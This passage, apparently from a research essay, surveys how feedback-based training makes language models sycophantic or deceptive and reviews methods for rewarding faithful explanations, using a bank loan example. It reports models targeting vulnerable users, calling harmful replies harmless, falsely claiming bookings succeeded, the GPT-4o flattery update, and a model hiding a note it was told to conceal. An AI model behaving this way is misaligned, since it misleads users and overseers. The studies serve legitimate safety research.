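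The ratings from 98 percent of users could not override those from the rest, because the formula for the best solution applies to each input separately. If the input shows what kind of user is asking, the majority's ratings affect only the replies to the majority. A small group gives the model fewer examples to learn from, but the incentive is just as strong. If a few applicants wrote in a way that showed they would trust anything the bank told them, training could teach the model to give them explanation A while giving others B.

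Such behaviour is also hard to find. If it affects only 2 percent of users, a test on 1,000 randomly chosen users would include about 20 of them. On two public tests for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy) and one for toxic language, the trained models often scored about the same as before. The model that had learned to single out the 2 percent showed no difference at all. When the researchers asked trained models to justify a harmful reply, the models usually described it as harmless, so their explanations would not have revealed the problem either.

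These results show what training can produce when some feedback is exploitable, but they don't measure how much real feedback is exploitable. The researchers wrote the instructions that made the simulated users exploitable, and they call the setting with risky decisions unrealistic. However, harmful behaviour also increased in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, so the pattern is not limited to one model.

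### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Six months later, a similar failure reached the public. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

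OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Its second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

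Before the release, OpenAI's evaluations on fixed sets of questions generally looked good, but none of those required for a release measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. Such trials rely on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so this one largely measured the same approval that the new reward encouraged. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the favourable results and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

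OpenAI first changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, then restored the previous version. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process, to let problems such as deception and unreliability block a release even when user trials look good, and to give more weight to hands-on testing. Volunteers would try the model before some releases. In its first post, OpenAI said it was revising how it used feedback to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

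This is the clearest case from a real product, but OpenAI published no experiment that separated the effect of the thumbs reward from that of the other changes. It wrote only that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift, and did not report in either post how many users came to believe something false. Williams and colleagues noted in 2024 that it was still unclear how much of sycophancy in general comes from reinforcement learning and how much comes from the text that models learn from first.

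### Better raters, mixed rewards and honesty training

One could object that all these models learned from poor feedback, and that a careful developer would use better raters, combine approval with other rewards, and train the model to be honest. The case for better-informed raters is the strongest. Rewarding known correct answers made Wen and colleagues' models more accurate, with a far smaller increase in misleading replies. The re-run by Chandna and colleagues suggests that a reward model learned from ordinary human preferences can do much good once it sees the full passage. But this approach requires somebody to have the missing information. A bank employee can look for mistakes in a file, but neither an annotator nor the applicant knows what drove the decision.

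Another option is to correct for what raters miss. Lang and colleagues tried this in four simple simulations where ordinary training had chosen the wrong behaviour. The correction led to the best behaviour in three, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. The method also requires knowing what raters believe about what they can't see, and even that may not be enough. If the applicant receives the same message whether or not the lookup ran, her ratings reveal only the average value she places on the two outcomes, and more ratings won't show how she values each one.

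Combining rewards seems to help as long as approval has little weight. OpenAI's account implies that its main reward had worked until the update weakened it, though nobody knew beforehand how much weakening would be too much. Meta's chatbot learned its misplaced farewells even though hearts had much less weight than helpfulness. A second reward can also miss the same errors as the first. Annotators who judge only the text of a reply would believe a false claim about the lookup as readily as the applicant does.

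The evidence on honesty training is the weakest. Williams and colleagues added two public safety datasets to their training data, and these made up as much as 75 percent of the examples in some runs. This reduced the harmful behaviour only a little, although the models did better on tests for sycophancy and toxicity. The researchers also had a second language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. That often helped, but in the booking task the model stopped claiming false successes and learned to talk users out of travelling instead. Both datasets cover helpful and harmless behaviour in general, so adding them is a weak test of training a model to be honest about a particular fact, such as whether a booking went through.

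The developer may not need the user's judgement for facts of that kind. A traveller who rates the conversation after arriving at the airport knows whether she has a ticket, but the booking system recorded the failed request immediately. The bank's computers also record whether a lookup ran, so a program could compare the model's claim with that record before the applicant reads it.

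## Can users be asked for better feedback?

Developers can keep basing the reward on people's feedback and try to improve that feedback by changing when they ask for it, what they ask, and what raters know when they answer. At the bank, such a change is worth making if it leads people to rate explanation B, which names the applicant's postcode, above explanation A, which cites her debts.

### Waiting for the outcome

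In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested delayed feedback in a simulated shop much like the one in their work on false product claims. A customer might ask for a television with 8K resolution, then choose among three products whose features only the chatbot can see. In ordinary training, she rates the chatbot straight after choosing, so it can get a better rating by raising her expectations. In hindsight training, she rates it after learning whether the product she bought has the feature she asked for.

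The researchers had a larger language model play the customer and simulate the outcome, to avoid exposing real people to bad purchases. The model compared pairs of conversations, producing 10,000 training comparisons for each task. The researchers measured the customer's real benefit as a utility, which is 0 if she buys nothing, −1 if the product lacks the required feature, and otherwise the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price she paid. A customer who pays $1,860 for a suitable television when the cheapest suitable one costs $1,438 has a utility of 0.77.

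On a scale from −1 to 1, simulated customers gave one model trained on immediate feedback an average rating of 0.97, but their average utility was −0.71, so they would have done better to buy nothing. With hindsight training, the average rating was lower, at 0.41, but the average utility was higher, at 0.18.

The researchers then tested two trained models on 200 people in ten shopping scenarios.

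| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the choice (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (buyers returning the product) | 64% | 23% |

The first row shows why a thumbs-up button would not have revealed the problem. The participants tested the models but supplied none of the training feedback. In a separate check with 30 people, the simulated customer preferred the same shop as the majority in all ten scenarios. This is reassuring, but whether a television has 8K resolution is easier to simulate than most consequences of advice.

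Liang and colleagues argue that hindsight helps even if the simulated outcomes are sometimes wrong, since the simulator is not shown the conversation and the chatbot cannot influence its mistakes. Utility was still positive, at 0.12, with a smaller and less accurate simulator. In the loan case, however, the simulated outcome has to come from the bank's own model, rerun at a lower debt ratio. If the bank asked a general language model to simulate the applicant reapplying with lower debts, the model would probably predict an approval, because lenders usually respond that way. The applicant would then give explanation A a good rating for a false reason.

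Real outcomes avoid this problem but take time. Liang and colleagues calculate how much an evaluator can miss by looking only N periods ahead. When she compares two ways of behaving, the error in the difference between their values is at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}{1-\gamma},$$

where γ is the weight of each period relative to the one before, and r_max and r_min are the best and worst possible rewards in a period. If a period is a month and γ is 0.95, a rating after six months can miss up to 70 percent of the largest possible difference, and a rating after two years up to 28 percent. The applicant needs the full two years, since nothing she sees before her second refusal contradicts explanation A.

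By then, the bank would hear only from people who had paid off their debts, applied to the same bank again and were willing to answer. Some of them would draw the wrong conclusion. An applicant who had also moved house might get the loan because of her new postcode but credit explanation A.

People also can't regret missing an option they never heard about. Liang and colleagues describe one failure in which a model trained with hindsight recommended a $950 dishwasher with adjustable racks and didn't mention a $770 one that also had them. The customer learned that her purchase met her requirement, so she had no reason to complain.

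### Predicting instead of liking

The bank could also ask people to use an explanation instead of asking whether they like it. A reader sees the refused application and one explanation of the refusal, then predicts what the model would decide if the application were different. The explanation's score is the number of correct predictions.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, describe how to make such a test fair. They first measure how well people predict the model's answers without an explanation. They require a prediction on every case, so that an explanation can't score well by applying to very few. They also balance cases where the model is right with cases where it is wrong, so that people can't succeed by giving the correct answer instead of predicting the model's.

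For the bank, the engineer reruns the model once more with the postcode deleted and a debt ratio of 20 percent, and the model approves. He then picks four cases. A sensible lender who thinks 36 percent is too high would agree with the model on two of them.

| Changed application | Model's decision | Prediction with no explanation | After explanation A | After explanation B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
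| Debt ratio 20%, same postcode | Refuse | Approve | Approve | Unsure, guesses |
| Debt ratio 50%, same postcode | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Debt ratio 36%, no postcode | Approve | Refuse | Refuse | Approve |
| Debt ratio 20%, no postcode | Approve | Approve | Approve | Approve |
| **Average points** | | **2** | **2** | **3.5** |

Explanation A scores no higher than common sense alone, while B scores 1.5 points higher. If the model initially writes each explanation half the time, training with β = 0.5 raises B's share to 95 percent. Training on the applicants' thumbs ratings instead raised A's share to 88 percent. The score also rewards completeness, because an explanation that also said her debts had made no difference would settle the first case and earn all four points.

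The result depends on who picks the cases. If the bank asked only about applicants with debt ratios above 36 percent, readers of A and B would both correctly predict a refusal every time. Ordinary cases also wouldn't distinguish the effect of the postcode from that of the applicant's telephone area code.

Nobody appears to have trained a language model to write explanations using people's predictions of its decisions as the reward. *Sequential Explanations with Mental Model-Based Policies* (2020) used such predictions to choose among eight ready-made explanations of an image classifier. After each round, a fixed rule picked an explanation for the kind of image on which the participant's predictions had been least accurate. Results varied widely among the 488 participants. *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior* (2018) used people's predictions to find a model that was easy to predict,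 which changes the model instead of its explanations.

Newer projects, such as *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), use a language model to make the predictions. The model can stand in for a person only if it reads explanations as a person would, but Hong and Roth's volunteers and language models often disagreed. The choice of language model also matters. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports that explanations by trained models helped weak predictors and misled strong ones, because the explanations made confident, specific claims about changed cases, and those claims were often wrong.

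The closest attempt with real human data is by Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*. Volunteers read a short text with a list of features to look for and decided whether a person or an AI had written it. The researchers collected 21,263 such decisions and trained a small network, the simulator, to predict them. They then rewarded a language model for explanations that the simulator expected to lead people to the right answer. Leaving out a penalty for length, the reward was

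$$r = \max(1 + \log q,\; -5),$$

where q is the predicted probability that a reader decides correctly. An explanation with q = 0.9 earns 0.89, one with q = 0.5 earns 0.31, and one with q = 0.1 loses 1.30, so training punishes misleading a reader more than it rewards helping one.

In a new randomised experiment, people who read the trained model's explanations were right 63.7 percent of the time. During data collection, readers of the original explanations had been right 51.3 percent of the time, barely better than chance. These were different groups of people, but within the new experiment, the trained model's explanations also beat those produced by several other training methods by 8 to 12 percent. One of those methods was training on preferences, although a language model supplied the preferences.

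The method would work for the bank if readers predicted the model's decisions instead of judging who wrote a text. But Shu and colleagues rewarded correct judgements about the texts, which don't show how the model reached a conclusion. The model may also have learned to hint at its verdict by listing suspicious features whenever it classified a text as AI-written.

They took four months to collect their data from 2,452 unpaid volunteers, who had come to a website about detecting fake media and made fewer than nine decisions each on average. A refused applicant has much less reason to predict the outcomes of four imaginary applications, so the bank would have to pay testers. Hase and Bansal paid trained students $15 an hour. Even with about 180 to 320 responses per method and type of data, their estimates of how much each method helped had margins of error of 9 to 13 percentage points. So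 the bank would need a great many predictions, though each takes only minutes.

### Help from a second model

A rater might also judge better with help from another language model that points out flaws, argues the other side or finds evidence. But that model can be wrong, and raters may believe it.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 items. Raters judged, for example, whether an agent's plan was unsafe or a model's statement was deceptive. Some raters worked alone, some saw up to three candidate answers with reasons, in random order, and others received the task in smaller parts, many of which the model had already filled in. A group's answer was the most common answer among three raters.

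| | Candidate answers with reasons | Task divided into parts |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all items, without and with help | 62.5% → 61.7% | 62.5% → 64.5% |
| Accuracy where the AI alone was wrong | 36.7% → 20.6% | 36.2% → 21.8% |
| Change where the AI alone was right | +7.3 points | +11.5 points |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but raters became much worse at catching the AI's mistakes, which is what a developer needs them for. This happened even when the correct answer was listed. On one set of items about deception, raters who chose from the list picked the right answer only 11 percent of the time when the AI's top answer was wrong and another candidate was right. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons are observational. They also sorted the items by the answers the AI gave on its own, which could differ from the advice a rater saw.

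*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025) compared different kinds of help more directly. In this Google DeepMind study, paid raters checked the accuracy of sentences written by Gemini, including 280 on which an AI fact-checker had low confidence. On these 280, showing raters search results and quoted evidence without commentary raised their accuracy from 69.3 to 73.3 percent. When raters also saw the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict, they did better where it was right and significantly worse where it was wrong, so they gained little overall. Showing them an argument for each verdict neither misled nor helped them.

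The benefit of evidence also disappeared with practice. In a later round with the same pool of raters, unassisted accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1 to 82.7 percent. Evidence no longer made a measurable difference on the hard sentences, and showing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence now made raters less accurate. The earlier results are probably a better guide to the loan applicant, who will rate only one refusal and so won't get any practice.

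In the bank example, this suggests showing the applicant the engineer's reruns without adding an opinion. A helper that has only the text of explanation A can confirm that 36 percent of 3,000 euros is 1,080 euros and that lenders care about debts. This would make A more convincing, and training would then reward the helper's mistake. The helper's criticism is useful only if the helper has information about the decision that the applicant lacks.

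Assisted rating is slow. Jain and colleagues got about 14 ratings an hour in the experiments that compared kinds of help. Their raters, like Shi and colleagues', were paid participants recruited through a platform, and had no stake in the outcome, unlike someone who has just been denied a loan.

A bank could check for persuasion by planting mistakes in the helper's output. In *EduPanel* (2026), 12 experts scored teaching videos alone and then again after seeing an AI's scores, some of which the researchers had changed by at least two points. If the bank's raters followed the planted mistakes, the bank would know that their ratings partly reflected the helper's influence.

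### Separate ratings and expert raters

An applicant who is angry about the refusal may give the explanation a low rating for that reason. The bank could ask her to rate the decision and the explanation separately, and then compare explanations only among people who disliked the decision equally. It should ask about the decision first, because explanation B could make the refusal seem less fair. The second question takes almost no effort to add and causes no delay, but the bank will still hear only from people who bother to rate, and some of them may skip the second question once they have complained about the decision.

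There seems to be no direct test of whether people can keep the two judgements apart, but there is reason to doubt it. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) finds that users' evaluations of language models reflect their expectations more than the models' performance. An applicant who expects banks to be fair might therefore rate explanation A higher than one who doesn't, whichever question she is answering.

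Even a rating of the explanation alone would not show whether the explanation is true. Hase and Bansal asked trained students to rate how well explanations revealed the reasons for a model's behaviour. The ratings didn't predict how much an explanation helped the students predict the model's behaviour when the input was changed. The students rated a combination of several methods among the best, but it did not clearly improve their predictions. The explanations were mostly lists of important features and similar examples rather than free text, but a false explanation would be unlikely to be easier to spot in a fluent paragraph.

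Expert raters can catch more than users can. A loan officer who has the file would reject explanation C for its invented ratio of 52 percent, and a lawyer would notice that a postcode may be an unlawful reason. But experts cost more than users, there are fewer of them, and a bank's own staff might be reluctant to reward explanations that expose the bank to complaints. The loan officer may even be a worse judge of explanation A than the applicant, because he would have refused her for the reason it gives. If he prefers B after seeing the engineer's reruns, it is because they show what changed the decision, and the applicant could have read them too.

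## Can the reward check an explanation against the model's behaviour?

The engineer's reruns already distinguish explanation B from explanation A, so the bank could compute a reward from them without asking anyone's opinion. A program would change one item in an application, record whether the decision changed, and check whether the explanation agrees with the result. Ferreira and colleagues' remedy also relied on reruns, but a reward model still judged the text. Several newer methods directly reward agreement between the explanation and the model's behaviour.

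### Rewarding a match between influence and mention

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, inserted a short piece of text into a question and compared a model's answers with and without it. Some insertions were single random words, such as "smilingly". Others were opinions, such as a remark that the user's teacher believes the answer is B, and these always favoured a wrong answer. Let I be 1 if the insertion changed the answer, and let M be 1 if the explanation mentioned the insertion. The reward is

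$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } M = I,\\ 0 & \text{if } M \neq I. \end{cases}$$

An explanation earns a point if it mentions an insertion that mattered or leaves out one that didn't. The bank can run the same test on items already in the application. Deleting the postcode turns the refusal into an approval, so B earns a point for mentioning the postcode, and A, which doesn't mention it, earns none. Lowering the debt ratio to 20 percent changes nothing, so B earns a second point for leaving out the debts, and A, which mentions them, again earns none. An explanation that mentioned both would earn one of the two points. B averages one point more per test than A. With β = 0.5, this lead raises B's share from 50 to 88 percent, the same advantage that thumbs ratings gave A.

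To measure success over many questions, Cheah and colleagues use the phi coefficient, a correlation between two yes/no variables. Suppose the bank runs 100 such tests with these results:

| | Explanation mentions the factor | Explanation leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| Factor changed the decision | 30 | 20 |
| Factor made no difference | 5 | 45 |

The formula multiplies the two counts where mention and influence agree, subtracts the product of the other two, and divides by the square root of the product of the row and column totals:

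$$\phi = \frac{30 \times 45 - 20 \times 5}{\sqrt{50 \times 50 \times 35 \times 65}} \approx 0.52.$$

A phi of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship. The average reward in this example is 0.75, because mention and influence agree in 75 of the 100 cases.

The average reward alone can be misleading. If the factor had changed only 5 of the 100 decisions, a model that never mentioned it would earn 0.95. Its phi would count as zero, but the model is trained on the reward. The researchers therefore chose their questions so that the insertion mattered in half of them. A real bank would find this harder. The unmentioned factors that Arcuschin and colleagues found in lending changed only a small share of decisions, so the bank would have to rerun many applications to find enough where the postcode mattered.

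### What the training changed

Cheah and colleagues used GRPO to train two 8-billion-parameter models, one Llama and one Qwen, with 16 explanations per question. The model gave its answer before the explanation, and only the explanation earned a reward. Training one model took about 60 hours on a single graphics card. The table gives phi on questions held out from training.

| Model and insertion in the test | Before training | Trained on the same kind of insertion | Trained on the other kind | New question sets, before → after training on the same kind |
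|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, random word | 0.05 | 0.54 | 0.18 | −0.07 → 0.07 |
| Llama, opinion | 0.04 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.25 |
| Qwen, random word | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.07 → 0.09 |
| Qwen, opinion | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.07 | 0.05 → 0.69 |

The gains on familiar kinds of question are large, but a phi of 0.66 still means that, when half the insertions matter, at least one explanation in six mentions a factor that had no effect or leaves out one that did. On new sets of questions, Qwen kept its ability to disclose opinions and Llama kept some of it, but phi for random words stayed below 0.1 for both models.

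Training on one kind of insertion did little to improve phi for the other. The clearest exception was Llama, whose phi for random words rose from 0.05 to 0.18 after training on opinions. Cheah and colleagues describe this transfer the other way round, from random words to opinions, and take it as a hint that the model had learned a general rule linking influence to disclosure, because an odd adverb has so little in common with a teacher's opinion. But in their table, training on random words raised Llama's phi for opinions only from 0.04 to 0.06, so the support for a general rule is weak. A bank that trained its model to disclose the influence of postcodes could not assume that it would also disclose the influence of a surname.

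The researchers also used ordinary supervised examples to train models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their decision. For Qwen, the correlation between its answers and the truth rose from 0.24 to 0.55 for random words and from about −0.05 to 0.59 for opinions. Yet when these models explained a decision, they still tended not to volunteer what had influenced it.

The check for mentions is crude, because it looks for the inserted word or a close variant. In one question, adding "smilingly" to a sentence about a photo shoot changed Qwen's answer from yes to maybe. Before training, its explanation said that the sentence introduced the idea of smiling, which nothing had confirmed, but this scored zero because the exact word was missing. After training on opinions, the model gave almost the same explanation with "smilingly" in it and got the point. In another question,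 about Remy, who is in a hurry to give directions, the inserted word was "tutorially". The model answered that Remy would make sure the directions were accurate. After training, its explanation said that Remy would not worry about accuracy or about organising the directions in a "tutorially" fashion. This explanation contradicts the answer, but it got the full reward.

Training also made explanations shorter, especially those that mentioned no influence. A shorter explanation is less likely to name a factor that made no difference. The models could also have exploited the reward by copying more of the question to be sure of mentioning the influence, but they did not. "Your postcode counted against you" gets the same reward as a fuller explanation that tells the applicant how to complain. The researchers did not collect human ratings of whether the explanations were still clear or convincing.

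Another weakness is that the influence labels came from each model before training. If training changes the model's decisions, some of the labels become wrong, and Cheah and colleagues did not measure how many did. If the bank's model stopped using postcodes halfway through training, for example, training would still reward it for saying that the postcode had mattered. The bank could avoid this by rerunning the applications at intervals to update the labels, or by keeping one fixed model for decisions and training another to explain them.

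### Rewarding reasoning that helps predict the next answer

In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts replace the check for mentions with a test of prediction. Their reward applies to the reasoning a model writes before its answer. The method has five steps:

1. Make two versions of each question. In most of the experiments, the original contains a cue, such as a professor's opinion about the answer, and the changed version doesn't.
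2. Have the model reason about and answer both versions.
3. Show a second language model, the simulator, the original question, reasoning and answer, and ask it to predict the answer to the changed version. If the prediction is right, the reasoning counts as faithful.
4. Have an untrained copy of the model rewrite unfaithful reasoning so that it states the cue's influence. It has up to ten attempts to produce a version that leads the simulator to the right prediction.
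5. Train the model to make the faithful reasoning more likely and the unfaithful reasoning less likely, then repeat from the second step for up to six rounds.

In the bank example, the original application includes the postcode and the changed version omits it. If the model's reasoning attributes the refusal to the applicant's debts, the simulator wrongly predicts a second refusal. A rewritten version of the reasoning might treat the debts as acceptable and cite the postcode as counting against her. The simulator then correctly predicts an approval.

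For each pair of a faithful and an unfaithful text, training minimises

$$L = -R\,\log p(\text{faithful}) - 0.4\,R\,\log\left(1 - p(\text{unfaithful})\right),$$

where p is the probability that the model assigns to the reasoning together with its answer. The weight R depends on what the simulator would have predicted from the answer alone. Reasoning gets a weight of 5 if it turns a wrong prediction into a right one or a right prediction into a wrong one. This gives more credit for information that the reader lacked, much as NSG does.

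The results with cues are strong. On SNLI, a set of problems about whether one sentence follows from another, the simulator at first noticed 12 percent of the cases in which a cue had changed the answer of GPT-OSS-120B. After training it noticed 87 percent, with false alarms below 3 percent. A simulator that saw only the answers did not improve, so the gain came from the reasoning. For other comparisons, Hase and Potts combine both kinds of error in one score, the G-mean:

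$$\text{G-mean} = \sqrt{\text{share of influences noticed} \times (1 - \text{false-alarm rate})}.$$

A simulator scores zero if it always reports an influence or never reports one. Across four sets of questions, training raised the score by 31 to 48 points. A smaller model trained on exam questions also improved by 28 to 47 points on three other sets, one of them from medical exams. Accuracy usually changed by at most one or two points. In a separate comparison, describing the test in the prompt raised the score by 11 points, compared with 36 for training. Verbalisation fine-tuning, which teaches models to report such influences, raised it by 5 points, compared with 27 for this method.

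Testing whether an explanation lets a reader predict the model's behaviour is stricter than checking whether it mentions the user's opinion, as one example shows. A woman asked whether it was wrong to eat a doughnut that her husband had been saving, and the prompt added that the user thought it wasn't. Before training, the model mentioned the user's opinion, then argued from moral standards that eating the doughnut was not wrong. This explanation would have passed a check for mentions. After training, the model reasoned that it would normally call the act wrong but would adjust its response to match the user's view, so a reader can predict what it would say without the opinion.

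The model still deferred to the user, because this reward doesn't penalise any particular influence. The bank's model could also keep using postcodes, as long as it disclosed this in its reasoning. The applicant might not find out, since she would normally see only the reply. In another example, the prompt contained a note that marked a wrong answer as correct, with an instruction not to show it to the model. The trained model wrote in its reasoning that the marked answer was physically wrong, that it would give that answer anyway, and that it must not show the note.

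### Where prediction training falls short

The method helped much less when the changed versions were not about a planted cue. Hase and Potts had a language model write related questions, for example by reversing a question or asking it about something else, and kept those where the simulator disagreed with the model about the answer. In the main result, training improved predictions by about 2 points. On two of the four question sets, this was because the answers had become easier to predict even without the reasoning. On the other two, the reasoning's own contribution grew from 1.5 to 2.4 points and from 1.5 to 3 points. Training brought no gain on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. Training with cues did not help with these general questions, nor did training on general questions help with cues.

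A further experiment suggests one reason. The researchers put the cue into the changed version instead of the original, so the model had to describe how a cue it hadn't seen would affect it, and could only guess which cue to discuss. An explanation can disclose the effect of a postcode that is in the application, but it can't cover every fact that someone might later add.

Training also helped more with cues that argued for an answer than with cues that argued against one, such as a note marking an option as incorrect. On exam questions, it raised a large Qwen model's G-mean from 34 to 72 percent for the first kind of cue, but only from 53 to 57 percent for the second. With the second kind, the model learned its training examples perfectly but did not carry this over to new questions. The researchers have no firm explanation, though they mention earlier findings that language models handle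 negation poorly. The bank should test both kinds of cue, since its model could treat a postcode as evidence for refusal or against approval.

Rewriting the reasoning worked better than reinforcement learning that only sampled eight versions and rewarded the good ones. With rewriting, the G-mean on exam questions reached 78 percent in two hours, while reinforcement learning alone took more than ten. On cues the model had not seen in training, rewriting scored 81 percent and reinforcement learning about 67 percent. Reinforcement learning also lengthened the reasoning from 137 to 187 words, whereas rewriting barely changed its length. Rewriting supplies faithful examples where sampling produces none. It nearly always succeeded for cues, but its success rate stopped at 70 to 80 percent for general questions, so the researchers combined it with sampling for those.

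The reward covers the answer as well as the reasoning, so it can change the model's decisions. The simulator usually predicts that cues have no effect, so reasoning can usually correct its prediction only when the cue did change the answer. As a result, a reply that follows the cue and says so gets more weight than one that ignores the cue. Hase and Potts report that a weight above 5 can make models follow cues more often. They chose 5 because it kept the influence of cues roughly constant in large models. They also trained on the model's answers to the changed versions to keep those answers stable. At the bank, a badly chosen weight could lead the model to refuse more people because of their postcodes, while explaining each refusal truthfully.

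A language model made every prediction in these experiments, so the gains for human readers may be smaller. But human and model readers are unlikely to disagree about what a plain statement that the explaining model is deferring to a professor means.

### Using a separate model to explain

If training a model to explain can change its decisions, the bank could leave the deciding model alone and train another to explain its decisions. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this for reward models, whose decisions consist of scoring one reply above another. The explainer reads both replies and suggests reasons for the higher score, such as the use of bullet points. A language model then adds the suggested feature to the lower-scoring reply and removes it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible. The reason passes if the first edit raises the reward model's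 score and the second lowers it. The researchers used DPO to train the explainer to prefer reasons that pass.

They tested the explainer on 300 new pairs of replies for each of three reward models. The table gives results for one explainer with 4 billion parameters and for OpenAI's GPT-4o, which received no special training.

| Reward model | Reasons that pass both edits: GPT-4o | Explainer before DPO | After DPO | Reasons that point to the preferred reply, after DPO |
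|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 35.6% | 32.3% | 48.4% | 91.6% |
| Skywork | 35.0% | 27.1% | 41.4% | 86.2% |
| RM-Mistral | 38.1% | 38.0% | 42.9% | 86.8% |

The last two columns measure different things. For the last column, another language model read a single reason and chose the reply that the reason described better. It chose the higher-scoring reply about nine times in ten, although fewer than half the reasons passed both edits. A feature can distinguish the preferred reply without having raised its score, just as a high debt ratio might distinguish refused applicants without having caused the model to refuse them.

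Reasons that do pass the check can reveal faults in the reward model. One prompt asked for the solution of 2v − 24 + 26 = 0, which is −1. One reply worked through the steps and got 24, and the other just gave 4. The reward model scored the first higher, and the explainer gave its step-by-step presentation as a reason. Adding steps to the short reply raised its score, and removing them from the long reply lowered that reply's score, so the reward model was giving higher scores for steps that led to a wrong answer.

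He and colleagues used such findings to make training examples in which the worse reply had the superficial feature. Training on these examples raised RM-Mistral's score on a test of resistance to reward hacking from 70.2 to 78.7 percent. The same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2 percent, so most of the improvement did not depend on the explanations. The bank might benefit more from the diagnosis. If it trained a reward model on applicants' ratings, it could use an explainer of this kind to discover that mentioning a postcode lowers the score before using that score for training.

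The method depends on edits that change only the feature being tested. Language models made the edits and judged their quality, rating most of them 9 or 10 out of 10. But if an edit meant to add bullet points also makes the reply clearer, the method attributes the effect of both changes to the bullet points. Deleting a postcode from a form is much less likely to cause this problem than rewriting a paragraph.

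### Training models to describe themselves

A separate explainer may lack information that the deciding model has about itself. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, tested this by training one copy of a model to describe another copy that stayed fixed. They used supervised training on measured results, not reinforcement learning. For one task, they gave Qwen3-8B exam questions with a hint such as "Hint: A", then removed the hint and recorded how the model answered. The explainer had to say whether removing the hint would change the answer, and to what.

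The trained copy of Qwen got both parts right 83.4 percent of the time, compared with 58.1 percent for a Llama model of the same size trained on the same measurements. Without this training, Qwen got both parts right only 8.9 percent of the time. It predicted a change in just 8.6 percent of cases, although about half the answers did change. The researchers also replaced part of Qwen's internal activity with activity from a different input, and asked how Qwen's output would change. Qwen scored 64.0 percent on these questions and Llama scored 54.1 percent.

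The 25-point gap on the hint test is much larger than the 2 to 4 points that Mayne and colleagues found when they replaced self-explanations with those of other models. The tests differ too much for a direct comparison, but training may bring out information that models make little use of when they explain themselves unprompted. Keeping the original model for decisions and using a trained copy to explain them would also suit the bank, because the original would not change and the measurements would remain valid. Li and colleagues say that developers must check such descriptions against more rigorous tests when the stakes are high. They also warn that a model that better understands its own workings could become better at deception.

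Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, trained models to report how much weight they give to different considerations. They first had GPT-4o and a smaller version of it imitate the choices of 100 invented decision-makers, such as Macbeth shopping for a flat. Each decision-maker compared options on five attributes and chose the one with the higher score:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i\,a_i.$$

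Here a is an option's value on an attribute, such as its ceiling height, and w is a random weight between −100 and 100. The models saw only the choices, not the weights. The researchers then used new choices to estimate the weights each model was using, and asked the model to report them.

Even without practice in reporting, GPT-4o reported weights that correlated with its actual weights at 0.54, and the smaller model did so at 0.50. Training the models on correct reports for half of the decision-makers raised the correlations for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75. The weights were random, so the models could not have guessed them from common sense. The correlations were only 0.10 and about zero for the original models, which had not learned the choices.

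The improvement extended to preferences the researchers had not trained into the models. For 100 new decision-makers, correlations rose from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70. Common sense is harder to rule out as an explanation here, since a model can guess that most buyers like more space. Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether the models were introspecting or had learned a habit of reporting accurately.

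The bank could use this method to have its model report weights for income, debts and postcode. But the question lists those attributes, and the question in Li and colleagues' test names the hint, so both projects show only that a model can learn to answer accurately about a factor somebody asks about. That ability is not enough, because Cheah and colleagues' models detected influences without disclosing them. The applicant would have to ask about her postcode, which she has no reason to suspect.

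### What could fool each method

These methods avoid the main problem with approval because they don't reward an explanation for pleasing its reader, but each can still reward a misleading one.

| Method | What it rewards or teaches | What could succeed and still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Cheah and colleagues | Mentioning a factor exactly when it changed the decision | Mentioning the factor in passing, or denying that it mattered |
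| Hase and Potts | Letting a language model predict the answer to a changed input | Blaming a related factor that leads to the same predictions |
| He and colleagues | Naming features whose addition and removal move the score | Naming a feature when the edit also changed something else |
| Li and colleagues, Plunkett and colleagues | Matching measured influences or weights | Answering correctly when asked, and staying silent otherwise |

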